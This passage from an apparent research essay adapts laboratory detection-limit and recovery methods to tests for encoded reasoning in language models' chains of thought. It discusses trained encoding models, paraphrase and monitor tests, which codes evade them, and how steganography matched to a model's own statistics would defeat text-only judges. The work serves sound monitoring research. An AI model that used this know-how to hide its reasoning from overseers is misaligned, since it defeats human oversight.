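Anwar and colleagues' data show both quantities, though they don't calculate recovery. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on six different codes for the applicant's nationality and checked that each copy decided every loan correctly from the original summaries. They then reworded 1,000 summaries per code, using the light and heavy prompts whose side effects on blanks were two to three points. The percentages below assume a known dose of 30 points, the difference between perfect accuracy and the 70% achievable from the finances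 alone.

| Where the code sits | Loss, light rewording | Recovery | Loss, heavy rewording | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | 0 points | 0% | 39 points | 130% |
| Style of lists | 4 | 13% | 26 | 87% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 16 | 53% | 62 | 207% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50 | 167% | 50 | 167% |
| Which risks the summary covers | 0 | 0% | 5 | 17% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the facts | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
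| **Average** | **12** | **39%** | **30** | **101%** |

Heavy rewording had an average recovery of 101% because its errors offset each other. It missed one code completely, nearly missed another, and overstated three of the remaining four. If the tester flags any loss above 10 points (an assumed cut-off), light rewording detects two of the six codes and heavy rewording detects four. The other two are encoded in the meaning of the summary, so a stronger rewording prompt is unlikely to help.

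Some recoveries exceed 100% because these models had learned to look only for the code. When rewording removed it, they guessed and scored about 50%, instead of using the applicant's finances to score 70%. With the synonym code and heavy rewording, accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the rewording often replaced one synonym with the other and so reversed the signal. The dose could reasonably be set at either the 30 points that the code adds to what a sensible model could score without it, or the roughly 50 points that this particular model loses when the code turns into noise. Using 50 would lower every recovery in the table by two-fifths, so a recovery reported without its denominator is hard to use.

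### How laboratories judge recovery

The usual way to measure recovery in drug testing is a spiking study. ICH (2023) sets a minimum of nine measurements, with three repeats at each of three concentrations that cover the range in which the company will use the test. The company reports the average recovery with a confidence interval.

An evaluator who copies this design has to decide what counts as a repeat. Running the test three times on one encoding model shows how much the test itself varies, but not how much recovery varies between encoding models that learned the same code. That variation could be large, given that two of Roger and Greenblatt's six training runs failed to learn their codes. Training three models separately at each dose would be more informative but would take more compute.

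Three repeats also give only a rough estimate of recovery. If three models at one dose give recoveries of 30%, 40% and 50%, the average is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 65%. Pooling all nine measurements would narrow the interval to between 32% and 48% if they had the same average and spread. But pooling is valid only if recovery doesn't change with the dose, and the S-shaped curves above suggest that it often will.

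ICH doesn't set a number for acceptable recovery. It expects the company to write its criteria in a protocol before the study begins, and to base them on what the test is for. A company measuring the main ingredient of a tablet can require better recovery than one looking for traces of a contaminant. Experts from the US Pharmacopeia, writing in European Pharmaceutical Review, list the lack of recommended acceptance criteria among the guideline's gaps.

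EPA does put limits in its method, and has different ones for different kinds of sample. A laboratory has to pass three checks:

- Before it uses the method at all, it adds 100 to 500 parasites to each of four samples of clean water. Both the average recovery and the variation between the samples have to be acceptable.
- In every week in which it analyses samples, it repeats the test on at least one sample of clean water. If recovery is out of range, it has to stop work and find the cause.
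- For each new source of water, it splits a sample in two, adds parasites to one half, and compares the halves. It repeats this at least once for every 20 samples from that source.

The laboratory will lose some parasites during filtering, washing, magnetic separation and staining, before anyone can count them. Mud and iron in the water increase the losses. EPA acknowledges that some waters may prevent a laboratory from meeting the limits, but doesn't treat that as a reason to abandon the test. If the clean-water control passes and the river-water control fails, the laboratory knows that the water is the problem and can try extra cleaning steps.

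Evaluators could borrow this distinction. Short synthetic puzzles correspond to clean water, and long chains of thought about programming correspond to river water. If a test recovers a code from the puzzles but not the same code from the programming, the problem is the matrix, here the surrounding text, and training the encoding model better won't solve it. Evaluators could also examine the spike itself when recovery is low. EPA has laboratories check that more than half of the parasites on the slide look intact and, if they don't, go back to the original stock to see whether the damage was already there. Similarly, evaluators would check that the encoding model still uses its code before blaming the paraphrase test.

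Laboratories that measure drugs in blood also run controls alongside the real samples. Oman's Ministry of Health describes these controls as biological material to which the laboratory has added a known quantity of the drug. The control results help the laboratory decide whether the unknown samples in the same batch are valid.

### Why consistency can matter more

A test with low but steady recovery can be more useful than one whose recovery averages 100% but varies widely. Under *A119*, a checklist for the same parasite tests from Canada's laboratory accreditation body, CALA, laboratories state accuracy as the average recovery plus or minus two standard deviations. In its example, an average of 95% with a standard deviation of 25% gives a range of 45% to 145%.

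A hypothetical paraphrase test that always recovers between 35% and 45% of the code would give a better estimate than the test that averages 95%, even though it misses more than half of the code. If both tests show a 12-point loss, the code must be worth between 27 and 34 points under the steadier test, but could be worth anything from 8 to 27 under the other.

This argument holds only while recovery is high enough for the signal to stand out from random variation. Lower recovery shrinks the signal, which raises the smallest dose that the test can detect. If recovery is consistently zero, as it was for three of the six loan codes with light rewording, the test can't detect any dose.

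### Dividing a later result by the recovery

Suppose that testers have measured a recovery of 40% and then run the paraphrase test on a production model. After they subtract the loss in the blank, the model has lost 4 points. It's tempting to divide by 0.4 and report a code worth 10 points. (All the numbers in this example are assumptions.)

Correcting for the recovery rate is legitimate if the test recovers about the same share of small doses as of the doses in the study. The gap on school mathematics shows the error that results otherwise. Someone who calibrated the correction on fully enciphered text and then measured a text with 25% of its words in cipher would conclude, after subtracting the blank, that only about 10% were. The estimate is too low because the test recovers a smaller share of small doses than of large ones.

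Recovery also has to be similar for every code the model might plausibly be using. In the loan experiment, the average recovery after light rewording was 39%, almost exactly the figure in the example, but no single code had a recovery near 39%. Dividing by the average would overstate the code in active and passive sentences more than fourfold. It would not correct the result for the code in the capitals, because that result was zero. Testers can use the recovery for a specific code if they know which one the model is using, but otherwise they should report the recoveries separately, as a range of possible answers. Even then, a code that arose on its own may have a different recovery from one that researchers trained.

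Dividing the loss by the recovery rate also magnifies the uncertainty. If the 4-point loss has a margin of error of 2 points, the 10-point estimate has a margin of 5. The recovery rate adds further uncertainty because its interval from three repeats is 15% to 65%. Over that interval, a 4-point loss could mean that a code contributes between 6 and 27 points.

The correction is perhaps most useful for negative results, where people are least likely to apply it. If the measured loss is 0 ± 2 points, dividing by a recovery rate of 40% leaves the estimate at zero but widens the margin to 5 points. The testers have then probably ruled out a code of this kind worth more than 5 points, rather than 2. If recovery were 10%, they could rule out only a code worth more than 20 points.

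### Signals that fade as training continues

A correction also assumes that a larger dose gives a larger reading. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the paraphrase signal was clearest at early checkpoints and tended to weaken later, most visibly on the grid task. This is surprising if training is treated as increasing the dose, since a model that has seen more encoded examples should be better at encoding.

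Several things could cause it. The model may have learned to answer without its encoded reasoning, or to cope with damaged code words. Training may have made the chain of thought less useful overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the scores may have departed from the expected pattern partly because it was difficult to keep their encoding models accurate. The statistic could also be responsible. If the average change in score stayed at 0.04 while the spread of the scores grew from 0.05 to 0.08 (assumed values), Cohen's d would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

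Something similar happened in Anwar and colleagues' cipher experiment with GPT-4.1, and there the cause is easier to see. The task was to recover a secret from the model's chains of thought. With a Sentinel based on GPT-5, the gap rose from 15 points after 2,000 training examples to 56 after 5,000, then fell to 24 after 6,000. The Sentinel hadn't improved, and in fact recovered none of the secrets at the last stage. The encoding model had got worse, from 87% to 24%. Meanwhile, the normalised gap reached its maximum of 1, because the little that the model could still read was completely hidden from the Sentinel. Someone who looked only at the normalised gap would have picked this as the strongest control in the series, when it was one of the weakest. (The published fractions for this stage are all multiples of 1/85, which suggests 17 chains scored five times each, so the exact size of the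 drop is uncertain.)

Readings from some antibody tests also fall at high concentrations. These tests trap the target between two antibodies, one that holds it in place and one that carries a label. When there is far too much target, the two antibodies mostly bind separate molecules. Few molecules are then bound by both, so a very strong sample can look like a weak one. Laboratories call this the hook effect and check for it by diluting the sample. If the reading goes up, the original was too concentrated.

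The paraphrase test could conceivably overload too. For example, a rewording model that can't follow a heavily coded text might copy most of it word for word and leave the code intact. But the comparison is loose. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much their models depended on the code at each checkpoint, so the signal may have faded because the dose fell.

An evaluator could check whether the test's recovery has fallen by scrambling the coded values at every checkpoint and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss after rewording. If scrambling still lowers accuracy as much as before but rewording lowers it less, recovery has fallen. The evaluator could then try a form of dilution, translating some of the coded steps into plain words before rewording the text. If the signal rises, overload is a likely explanation.

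## Detection limits

Any test will miss a small enough code. Ordinary models also lose some accuracy when testers reword their chains of thought, and because the loss varies from run to run, the effect of a weak code can be indistinguishable from that variation. The detection limit is the smallest dose that a test finds with a stated high probability, usually 95%. Testers need this figure to know which codes a negative result can rule out. They also have to explain how they defined it, because chemists once used the term "detection limit" for very different numbers.

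In 1968, Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, collected eight definitions of the detection limit and applied them all to one measurement, a 10-minute count of a radioactive source using a detector with 10% efficiency and a background of 20 counts a minute. According to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a history from the bureau's successor, NIST, the eight limits spanned a factor of nearly 1000. Two laboratories with identical detectors could therefore have published very different limits without either making an arithmetic error.

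### The critical level and the detection limit

Currie distinguished the critical level, which is the cut-off for treating a signal as real, from the detection limit, which is the smallest amount that will reliably produce a signal above that cut-off. A laboratory attributes anything below the critical level to background. If results from blanks (samples containing none of the substance being measured) follow a normal distribution, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so a laboratory that accepts false alarms in 5% of blanks sets its critical level there.

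If a sample's true signal is exactly at the critical level, random variation puts about half of its results below that level, so the laboratory misses the sample about half the time. The detection limit is the true signal at which misses fall to 5%, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the critical level.

In Currie's example, the background over 10 minutes averages 200 counts. The standard deviation of random counts is the square root of their average, here about 14. The laboratory has to measure the background as well as the source, and subtracting one uncertain number from another raises the standard deviation by a factor of √2. To account for this, Currie multiplies the background's standard deviation by 2.33 to get a critical level of about 33 counts above background, and by 4.65 to get a detection limit of about 66. If the laboratory knows its background precisely from many earlier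 measurements, the multipliers fall to 1.64 and 3.29, which lowers the critical level to about 23 counts and the detection limit to about 47. Measuring the background more times can therefore lower the detection limit by almost a third without changing the detector.

Measuring an amount takes a stronger signal than detecting it. Currie also defined a determination limit, at which the uncertainty is 10% of the signal. Here that is about 200 counts, or three times the detection limit. A test for encoded reasoning could likewise detect a code reliably but give only a rough estimate of its size.

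NIST also quotes Currie's point that the critical level is used to judge a result, while the detection limit describes the measurement process. Testers can therefore work out the detection limit before testing a production model and decide whether the test is worth running.

### Why blanks are not enough

Clinical laboratories call the critical level the limit of blank. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give these formulas:

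$$\text{limit of blank} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{blank}}$$

$$\text{detection limit} = \text{limit of blank} + 1.645 \times \text{SD}_{\text{low dose}}$$

The second formula requires a sample that contains a low dose. Many laboratories used to measure only a blank, about 20 times, and set the detection limit at the average plus two standard deviations, or sometimes three, four or even ten. Armbruster and Pry quote an earlier criticism that this method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". They object that it provides no evidence that a low dose would produce a signal of that size.

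The same criticism applies to a tester who measures how much rewording harms ordinary models and then assumes that it would do more harm to a model that encodes its reasoning.

The formulas come from EP17, a Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) guideline. The current edition, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), covers commercial tests and tests that laboratories develop themselves. As Armbruster and Pry describe the guideline, a manufacturer should measure about 60 blanks and 60 low-dose samples, using at least two instruments and two batches of reagents. A laboratory only checking the manufacturer's figure can use 20. If more than 5% of the samples at the supposed detection limit fall below the limit of blank, the figure is too low, and the laboratory has to try a higher dose.

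The 20 measurements must come from more than one sample and more than one day. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* specifies at least two blank samples, two measurements of each and three days of testing. A tester of language models could similarly vary the blank model, the set of problems and the rewording model. Repeating the same comparison 60 times with only the random sampling changed would probably underestimate the standard deviation and therefore the detection limit.

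### From a loss of accuracy to a dose

Here is the calculation for a hypothetical paraphrase test, in which all the figures are assumptions. Rewording lowers the accuracy of blanks by 1.0 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For models with a small amount of encoded reasoning, the standard deviation is 1.8 points. The limits are

$$1.0 + 1.645 \times 1.5 \approx 3.5 \text{ points}, \qquad 3.5 + 1.645 \times 1.8 \approx 6.4 \text{ points}$$

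The testers would flag any model with a measured loss of more than 3.5 points. A model's true loss must be at least 6.4 points for them to flag it at least 95% of the time.

These limits are losses of accuracy, but a detection limit should be a dose, which here is the percentage of reasoning steps that are encoded. We also assume that each additional percent of encoded steps adds 0.5 points to the loss. The testers then subtract the 1.0 point that a blank would lose anyway and divide the remaining 5.4 points by 0.5, which gives a detection limit of about 11% of steps. In a chain of ten steps, the test would detect one encoded step about 92% of the time and two almost always. It would detect a model with 5% of its steps encoded only about half the time.

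ICH, whose guideline on drug testing supplied the rules for recovery, combines these steps in one formula:

$$\text{detection limit} = \frac{3.3\,\sigma}{S}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the response and $S$ is the slope, the rise in signal per unit of dose. The factor 3.3 is twice 1.645, rounded up. The formula uses one standard deviation for both blanks and low doses, so the limit in the example is 9.9% of steps with the blanks' value and 11.9% with the low-dose value. The guideline also allows laboratories to estimate $\sigma$ from the scatter of low-dose results around a fitted line, and suggests checking a calculated limit by testing samples known to be near it.

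That check matters because dividing by the slope assumes that the signal rises in proportion to the dose, which it did not do in the calibration experiment of Anwar and colleagues. Enciphering every word of the school mathematics text raised the steganographic gap by 60.2 points, an average of 0.6 points for each percent of words. If the standard deviation were 2 points (an assumption), the formula would put the detection limit at 11% of words. But enciphering 10% of the words raised the gap by only 1.4 points, and the 6.6-point rise needed for reliable detection came only when slightly more than 25% were in cipher. A slope measured at high doses would have made the test look more than twice as sensitive as it was.

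### Comparing two retrained copies

For the paraphrase-and-retrain test, part of the variation comes from the limited number of questions, and testers can calculate that part without any blanks. Roger compared two copies of a model on 1,500 answers each. If both copies are right 80% of the time (an assumption), the standard error of each copy's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1500}} \approx 1.03 \text{ percentage points}$$

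Currie multiplies this by 2.33 and 4.65 when the background is as uncertain as the sample, which gives 2.4 and 4.8 points here. A loss counts as detected only if the copy trained on reworded chains scores at least 2.4 points lower than the other copy. The true loss must be at least 4.8 points for the comparison to detect it 95% of the time. If the true loss were 2.4 points, the comparison would miss it half the time.

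With a recovery of 40%, as in the earlier hypothetical example, a code would have to add 12 points of accuracy to reliably cause a loss of 4.8 points.

The detection limit falls slowly as questions are added, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Lowering the limit to 1 point would require each copy to answer about 35,000 questions. Giving both copies the same questions and counting how often only one of them is right can lower the limit without adding questions. If two copies had an accuracy of 80% and unrelated errors, only one would be right on 32% of the questions. If that share were 15% instead (an assumption), the detection limit for 1,500 questions would fall from 4.8 to about 3.3 points.

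Smaller benchmarks have higher detection limits. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 used 30 questions with 16 answers to each. If all 480 answers were treated as independent, the detection limit would be about 8.5 points at the same assumed accuracy of 80%. Whether to treat them as independent depends on how the study defines its samples, and testers would also have to measure how much the result varies between questions.

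None of these limits includes variation between training runs. Two copies trained on the same chains can differ in accuracy because of the order of the examples and other random choices. If the standard deviation from this source is 1 point (an assumption), the detection limit for 1,500 questions rises from 4.8 to 6.7 points. Even with unlimited questions, it would be 4.7 points, because adding questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Training four copies on each version of the chains would halve this minimum to 2.3 points. Neither Roger nor Anthropic reports a detection limit that includes this variation, so 4.8 points is probably too low for Roger's experiment.

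Liu and colleagues' encoding models had average paraphrase scores between −0.020 and −0.048. If blanks average exactly zero and their scores on single questions vary as much as the encoding models' did, a tester could reliably detect the largest of these effects by averaging 16 questions, and the smallest by averaging about 50. But slightly clumsy rewording could easily lower a blank's average by 0.020 as well, and adding questions would only make that false alarm more certain. The detection limit then depends on how precisely the testers know the average score of a well-matched blank.

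### Tests that give only a verdict

If a judge reports only whether a text seems to contain hidden reasoning, testers have no signal whose standard deviation they can measure. They instead present many controls at each dose and count how many the judge flags. Westgard and Westgard (2020), in *Probit Analysis 1*, explain how clinical laboratories do this with tests for viruses. The detection limit is the concentration at which the test gives a positive result 95% of the time. The concentration at which it does so half the time corresponds to the cut-off.

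Laboratories rarely hit the 95% detection point exactly, so they test several concentrations and fit a curve. One common method, probit analysis, converts each detection rate into a number of standard deviations and fits a straight line to these numbers against the logarithm of the dose. Suppose that a judge flags 20% of texts when 5% of their sentences carry a code, 50% when 10% do, and 80% when 20% do. The line reaches 95% when about 39% of the sentences carry the code, which is nearly four times the dose that the judge detects half the time. The line may not stay straight so far above the highest tested dose, so the testers should then try controls near 39%.

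Estimates from such curves can be unstable. A study of one COVID-19 test reported a detection limit of 0.005 units of virus per millilitre, but Westgard and Westgard calculated 0.010 from its published data. When they removed the lowest point, which fitted the line poorly, the figure fell to 0.006. They recommend testing at least four concentrations that give intermediate detection rates, and plotting the data to show how well the line fits. Doses at which a judge flags every control or none contribute little to the fit.

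Probit analysis also assumes that the test will detect nearly everything at a high enough dose. That is doubtful for encoded reasoning, because light rewording caused no loss with three of the six loan codes. If higher doses made no difference for those three, a test on an equal mix of all six would flag at most about half of the controls, plus its usual false alarms. Testers should fit a separate curve for each kind of code and report any that never reaches 95%.

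Detection rates can also vary between encoding models that learned the same code. Food laboratories have a similar problem when several use one method. Macarthur and von Holst (2012), in *A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection*, propose estimating the range of detection probabilities within which 95% of laboratories or runs should fall. Plotting this range against concentration gives a range of detection limits. Testers could do the same with several independently trained encoding models, and the upper end of the range would be the safer limit to use for a new model.

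### How many controls a detection rate requires

Regulators often settle for 20 samples at the detection limit. FDA's *Template for Developers of Molecular Diagnostic Tests*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out a procedure for tests that detect the virus behind COVID-19:

1. Dilute the virus two- or threefold at a time and test three samples at each concentration.
2. Take the lowest concentration at which all three are positive as the preliminary limit.
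3. Test 20 samples at that concentration. It is the final limit if at least 19 are positive.

The series also has to include a concentration at which the test misses some samples. Otherwise, the true limit could be far below the lowest concentration the developer tried.

The FDA says developers should put inactivated virus into material from real patients, not synthetic genetic material into a clean solution, and run the whole procedure from sample preparation onwards. If a test covers several kinds of sample from the same part of the body, they should use the most difficult kind. For a test of encoded reasoning, that might mean using long chains of thought about programming instead of chains of thought about short puzzles.

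European rules for drug residues in food use the same number. The European Commission's Regulation 2021/808 requires screening tests to miss at most 5% of contaminated samples, and laboratories can show this by testing 20 blank samples with the drug added at one concentration. Under a 2024 amendment, a laboratory that misses more than 5% must raise the concentration and repeat the investigation. The 2021 rules also call for testing at least 20 blanks without the drug to check for interference.

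Twenty samples provide less assurance than the 95% rule suggests. If a test detects all $n$ of its controls, the lower 95% confidence bound on its true detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, the rate at which it would detect all of them only 5% of the time. The table gives bounds for perfect scores and for tests that miss some controls, assuming the controls are independent.

| Controls detected | Observed detection rate | Lower 95% bound |
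|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 88% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 99% | 95% |

To show with 95% confidence that a test detects at least 95% of controls, testers need it to detect 59 out of 59 controls, or 92 out of 93. Even a test with a true detection rate of 99% would have only a 55% chance of detecting all 59.

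The 19-of-20 rule produces errors in both directions. A test that detects 90% of samples has a 39% chance of passing, while one that detects exactly 95% has a 26% chance of failing. These error rates may be acceptable for virus tests, because developers also evaluate the tests on patient samples. Testers of encoded reasoning have no confirmed natural samples, so they have to rely more on controls.

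Fewer positive controls can be enough if testers use a dose well below the level of concern. The European Union Reference Laboratories' *EURL Guidance Document on Screening Method Validation* (2023) recommends 20 spiked samples when their concentration is at most half the level of concern, which is usually a legal limit, 40 when it is between half and nine-tenths of that level, and 60 when it is above nine-tenths.

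The earlier paraphrase example shows why this works. Suppose a tester detects 19 of 20 controls at half the dose of concern, and the true detection rate at that dose is only 78%, the lower bound. Under the same assumptions about blanks and variation, doubling the dose would raise the detection rate to more than 99%. This assumes the signal at least doubles too, so the tester would have to check that the signal doesn't level off between the two doses.

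The reference laboratories also prefer 20 different blanks to repeated tests of one. If a laboratory can't get that many, it should spike at least four different blanks and test each five times. Operators who read the results by eye shouldn't know which samples contain the drug. These precautions would be easy to apply to chains of thought, where a human reader who expects a code may be more inclined to find one.

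The European rules set no maximum for false alarms, because every positive sample goes on to a more specific confirmatory test. So laboratories can choose a cut-off that flags at least 95% of the spiked samples, and accept the extra confirmatory tests if it also flags many blanks. A judge of chains of thought that takes little compute could be used the same way if testers had a good method of confirming what it flags.

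### Blanks that don't follow a bell curve

The formulas for the limit of blank are open to a serious objection because they assume a normal distribution, which real blanks often don't have. Some instruments report every negative reading as zero, and contamination can produce an occasional high reading. Rewording a model's reasoning could give a similarly lopsided distribution if it usually does no harm but sometimes drops a number that the rest of the argument depends on.

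Suppose rewording causes no loss in 54 of 60 runs on blanks and a 10-point loss in the other six. The average loss is 1.0 point and the standard deviation is 3.0, so the formula puts the limit of blank at 5.9 points. Six of the 60 blanks, or 10%, exceed that limit, which is twice the false-alarm rate the test's designers intended. Measuring the standard deviation more precisely wouldn't help.

Linnet and Kondratovich (2004), in *Partly Nonparametric Approach for Determining the Limit of Detection*, avoid this by sorting the blanks from lowest to highest and setting the limit of blank at the value below which 95% of them fall. With 60 blanks, this is halfway between the 57th and 58th results, which is 10 points in the example. To get the detection limit, they add 1.645 times the standard deviation of the low-dose samples to the limit of blank, with a small correction for the number of samples.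 This step assumes that the low-dose results are roughly normally distributed, so the method is only partly nonparametric. If they aren't, the tester can look for the lowest dose at which 95% of the results exceed the limit of blank.

This method needs a fair number of blanks because it depends on the few highest results. With 20 blanks, the estimate is the average of the top two. There is a 36% chance that all 20 lie below the level that 5% of blanks truly exceed, in which case even the highest result would be too low a cut-off. With 59 blanks, that chance falls to 5%. The 60 measurements that Armbruster and Pry recommend are therefore about the minimum for a tester who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution.

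Averaging over many questions makes a normal distribution more plausible for a single model's accuracy, but not for differences between models. A test could cause little loss of accuracy on nine blank models and a large loss on the tenth, perhaps because that model handles an unfamiliar style poorly. Testing the first nine on more questions would not reveal this.

### What a larger body of text can reveal

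A company that runs a production model can collect far more chains of thought than any laboratory experiment has used. Research on steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, helps estimate how much the extra text should lower the detection limit.

In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), Cachin measures how detectable a hidden message is by the relative entropy between ordinary text and text that contains the message. Relative entropy is zero if the two kinds of text have identical statistics, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. If $P_C$ is the distribution of ordinary text and $P_S$ is that of text with a message, then any detector with a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$ has to satisfy

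$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log_2 \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_C \,\|\, P_S)$$

The usual definition of a detection limit sets the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5% each. No statistical test of the text can achieve those rates unless the total relative entropy is at least 3.8 bits.

Relative entropies add across independent pieces of text. Assuming each chain of thought contributes 0.01 bits, a tester needs at least 383 chains. For a sparse code, relative entropy falls roughly with the square of the density, so a code half as dense, carrying half as much in each chain, would contribute only about 0.0025 bits per chain, and the tester would need at least four times as many chains.

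The square-root law of steganography, which Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested on digital images in 2008, applies to any encoder whose output differs from ordinary material. The amount such an encoder can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the amount of material. With 100 times as much text, it can hide only ten times as much in total, or a tenth as much in each chain of thought. Testers who collect 100 times as much text should therefore be able to lower the lowest density of hidden content they can detect by a factor of ten. A model that used a code at a steady rate in all its work would become easier to detect over time.

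This result is encouraging, but it requires the tester to know what ordinary text from the model looks like, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that anyone can know this for chains of thought. Any error in the reference accumulates along with the signal from the code, so if the blanks come from a slightly different model, a large enough sample will show a difference whether or not there is a code. The law also helps much less with a code that a model rarely uses. If there is one coded plan among a million ordinary chains, the tester has only one useful chain.

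The law does not apply to an encoder whose text has exactly the same statistics as ordinary text. The relative entropy is then zero, and Cachin's bound implies that the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 100%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss at least 95% of the coded texts, so it would do no better than flagging 5% of all texts at random. Collecting more text would not help, because the total relative entropy would still be zero.

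Matching ordinary text this closely is very hard when the encoder has only a rough idea of its statistics. For a language model, the ordinary text is its own, so its internal probabilities define those statistics exactly. A program with access to the probabilities can in principle hide a random-looking message in the choices that the model would otherwise make at random. Hiding a message is different from reasoning, however, and nobody has shown that a model can reason through such a code by itself. Schulz and colleagues had difficulty training even imperfectly disguised codes, which suggests that it would be hard. The packing puzzle is perhaps the nearest example, since honest answers to it also consist of random selections.

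Cachin's bound limits judges and other tests that examine only the text. It doesn't limit the paraphrase test or the comparison of two readers, because these also measure what a model can do with the text. Rewording the text could destroy a statistically perfect code and lower the model's accuracy as much as destroying a clumsy code would. The detection limit would then depend on the test's recovery, the number of questions and the variation between blanks, all of which testers can measure.

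## Whether trained controls behave like encoding that arises on its own

Testers measure a detection limit on models they trained to encode their reasoning. The limit applies to a production model only if the test would respond in the same way to encoding that arose on its own. Clinical laboratories have the same concern about their control materials, and they call a control commutable if a test responds to it as it would to a patient's sample containing the same amount of the substance being measured.

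### How laboratories check a control

The control for a hormone test often starts as serum pooled from many donors. The manufacturer may then dilute it, add synthetic hormone or freeze-dry it, and any of these steps could change how the test responds to it.

Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, describe how to check whether a control behaves like patients' samples. (IFCC is the international federation of clinical chemists.) The laboratory measures the control and a set of patients' samples with the same two methods, then plots one method's results against the other's. The patients' samples scatter around a line, which can have any slope because the two methods don't have to agree. The laboratory then checks whether the control falls on the same line.

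If $d$ is the percentage by which the second method reads higher than the first, the laboratory calculates

$$\Delta = d_{\text{control}} - \text{average } d_{\text{patients}}$$

and compares $\Delta$ with a limit that it fixed beforehand. Suppose the limit is 10% and the second method reads 10% higher on patients' samples (both assumptions). A control on which it reads 14% higher, give or take 3, has a $\Delta$ between 1% and 7% and passes. A control on which it reads 25% higher, with the same uncertainty, fails. If the reading is 18% higher, $\Delta$ lies between 5% and 11%, and the result is inconclusive.

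Miller and colleagues want the limit to depend on how large an error would change a medical decision. Older procedures based it on the scatter of patients' results, so an imprecise method gave a wider limit and made it easier for a control to pass.

A control can pass with one pair of methods and fail with another. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) state in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that commutability is not a universal property of a material. An encoding model that is a good control for the paraphrase test could therefore be a bad one for a test that reads the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers).

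The least artificial control does not always behave most naturally. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* (Toll, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 controls for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, with 80 patients' samples, using three test kits. The least processed control, frozen pooled serum with nothing added, did not clearly pass any of its six comparisons. Three freeze-dried controls with synthetic hormone added passed all of theirs. Controls with a modified version of the hormone, which carries two extra sugar chains, mostly failed. The study based its limits on the scatter of the patients' samples, so this is not a strict test by IFCC's standard, but it is a good reason not to judge a control by how natural it looks. A chain of thought from an encoding model could read like a production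 model's and still respond differently to rewording.

### Measuring real samples twice

Laboratories that measure drugs in blood prepare their controls by adding a drug to blank blood or plasma. ICH warns in its guideline M10 that samples from people who took the drug may behave differently from these controls. The body may have turned some of the drug into other compounds, which can change back into the drug during storage. Other medicines in the blood can also interfere.

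So the laboratory measures some of the real samples again on another day, which is called incurred sample reanalysis. It repeats 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of any beyond that. For at least two-thirds of the repeats, the two results must differ by no more than 20% of their average, or 30% for tests that use antibodies or similar binding reagents. For example, results of 100 and 120 differ by 18% of their average, which is within the 20% limit.

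Testers could reword the same chains of thought from production models again, with fresh randomness, and see whether the loss of accuracy was about the same. They could do this today because it doesn't require knowing what the samples contain. If the two losses differed much, that would reveal a problem that short, tidy controls might not have, such as a rewording model that handles very long chains erratically.

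The percentage rule would not work, though, because most of the losses are close to zero. Losses of 0.5 and −0.3 points (assumed values) are both negligible, but they differ by eight times their average. Testers would need a limit in percentage points instead. More importantly, a test that misses a code every time gives perfectly consistent results, so reanalysis can show that a test is unstable on real samples but not that it misses a code they contain.

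### No natural sample to compare

Comparing trained controls with natural samples of encoded reasoning would answer the question directly, but Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They list three possible reasons: current training puts little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models have too little control over their chains of thought, or the skill is hard to learn. The strange passages from o3 can't serve as natural samples because nobody knows whether they encode anything.

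Clinical chemists can assess a reference material even when no reference method exists. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* describes such a case for a blood protein. The researchers used as their standard of comparison the average of three methods whose readings of the reference material were within about 20% of the expected values. They still had patients' samples to measure, however. Testers of encoded reasoning could also average their several imperfect methods, but they have no examples of encoding that arose on its own to measure.

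If the paraphrase test finds the first natural sample of encoded reasoning in a production model, a comparison based on that sample would make the test look better than it is, because it would leave out the codes the test missed. A sample found another way would be far more useful, for example if a company noticed that a penalty in training had led a model to encode its reasoning.

### Reasons to think the controls are too easy

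Researchers usually make an encoding model by training it on thousands of similar examples of one behaviour, and this kind of narrow training leaves its own traces in the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, including ones trained to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. None was an encoding model, but their training was of the same general type.

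Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after its narrow training. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations between the two versions, then translated the averages into words. This produced words about the training topic, even though the text was unrelated to it. They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified at least the broad aim for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

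General conversational training left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, in which the model learns to represent a theme all the time because every training example shares it.

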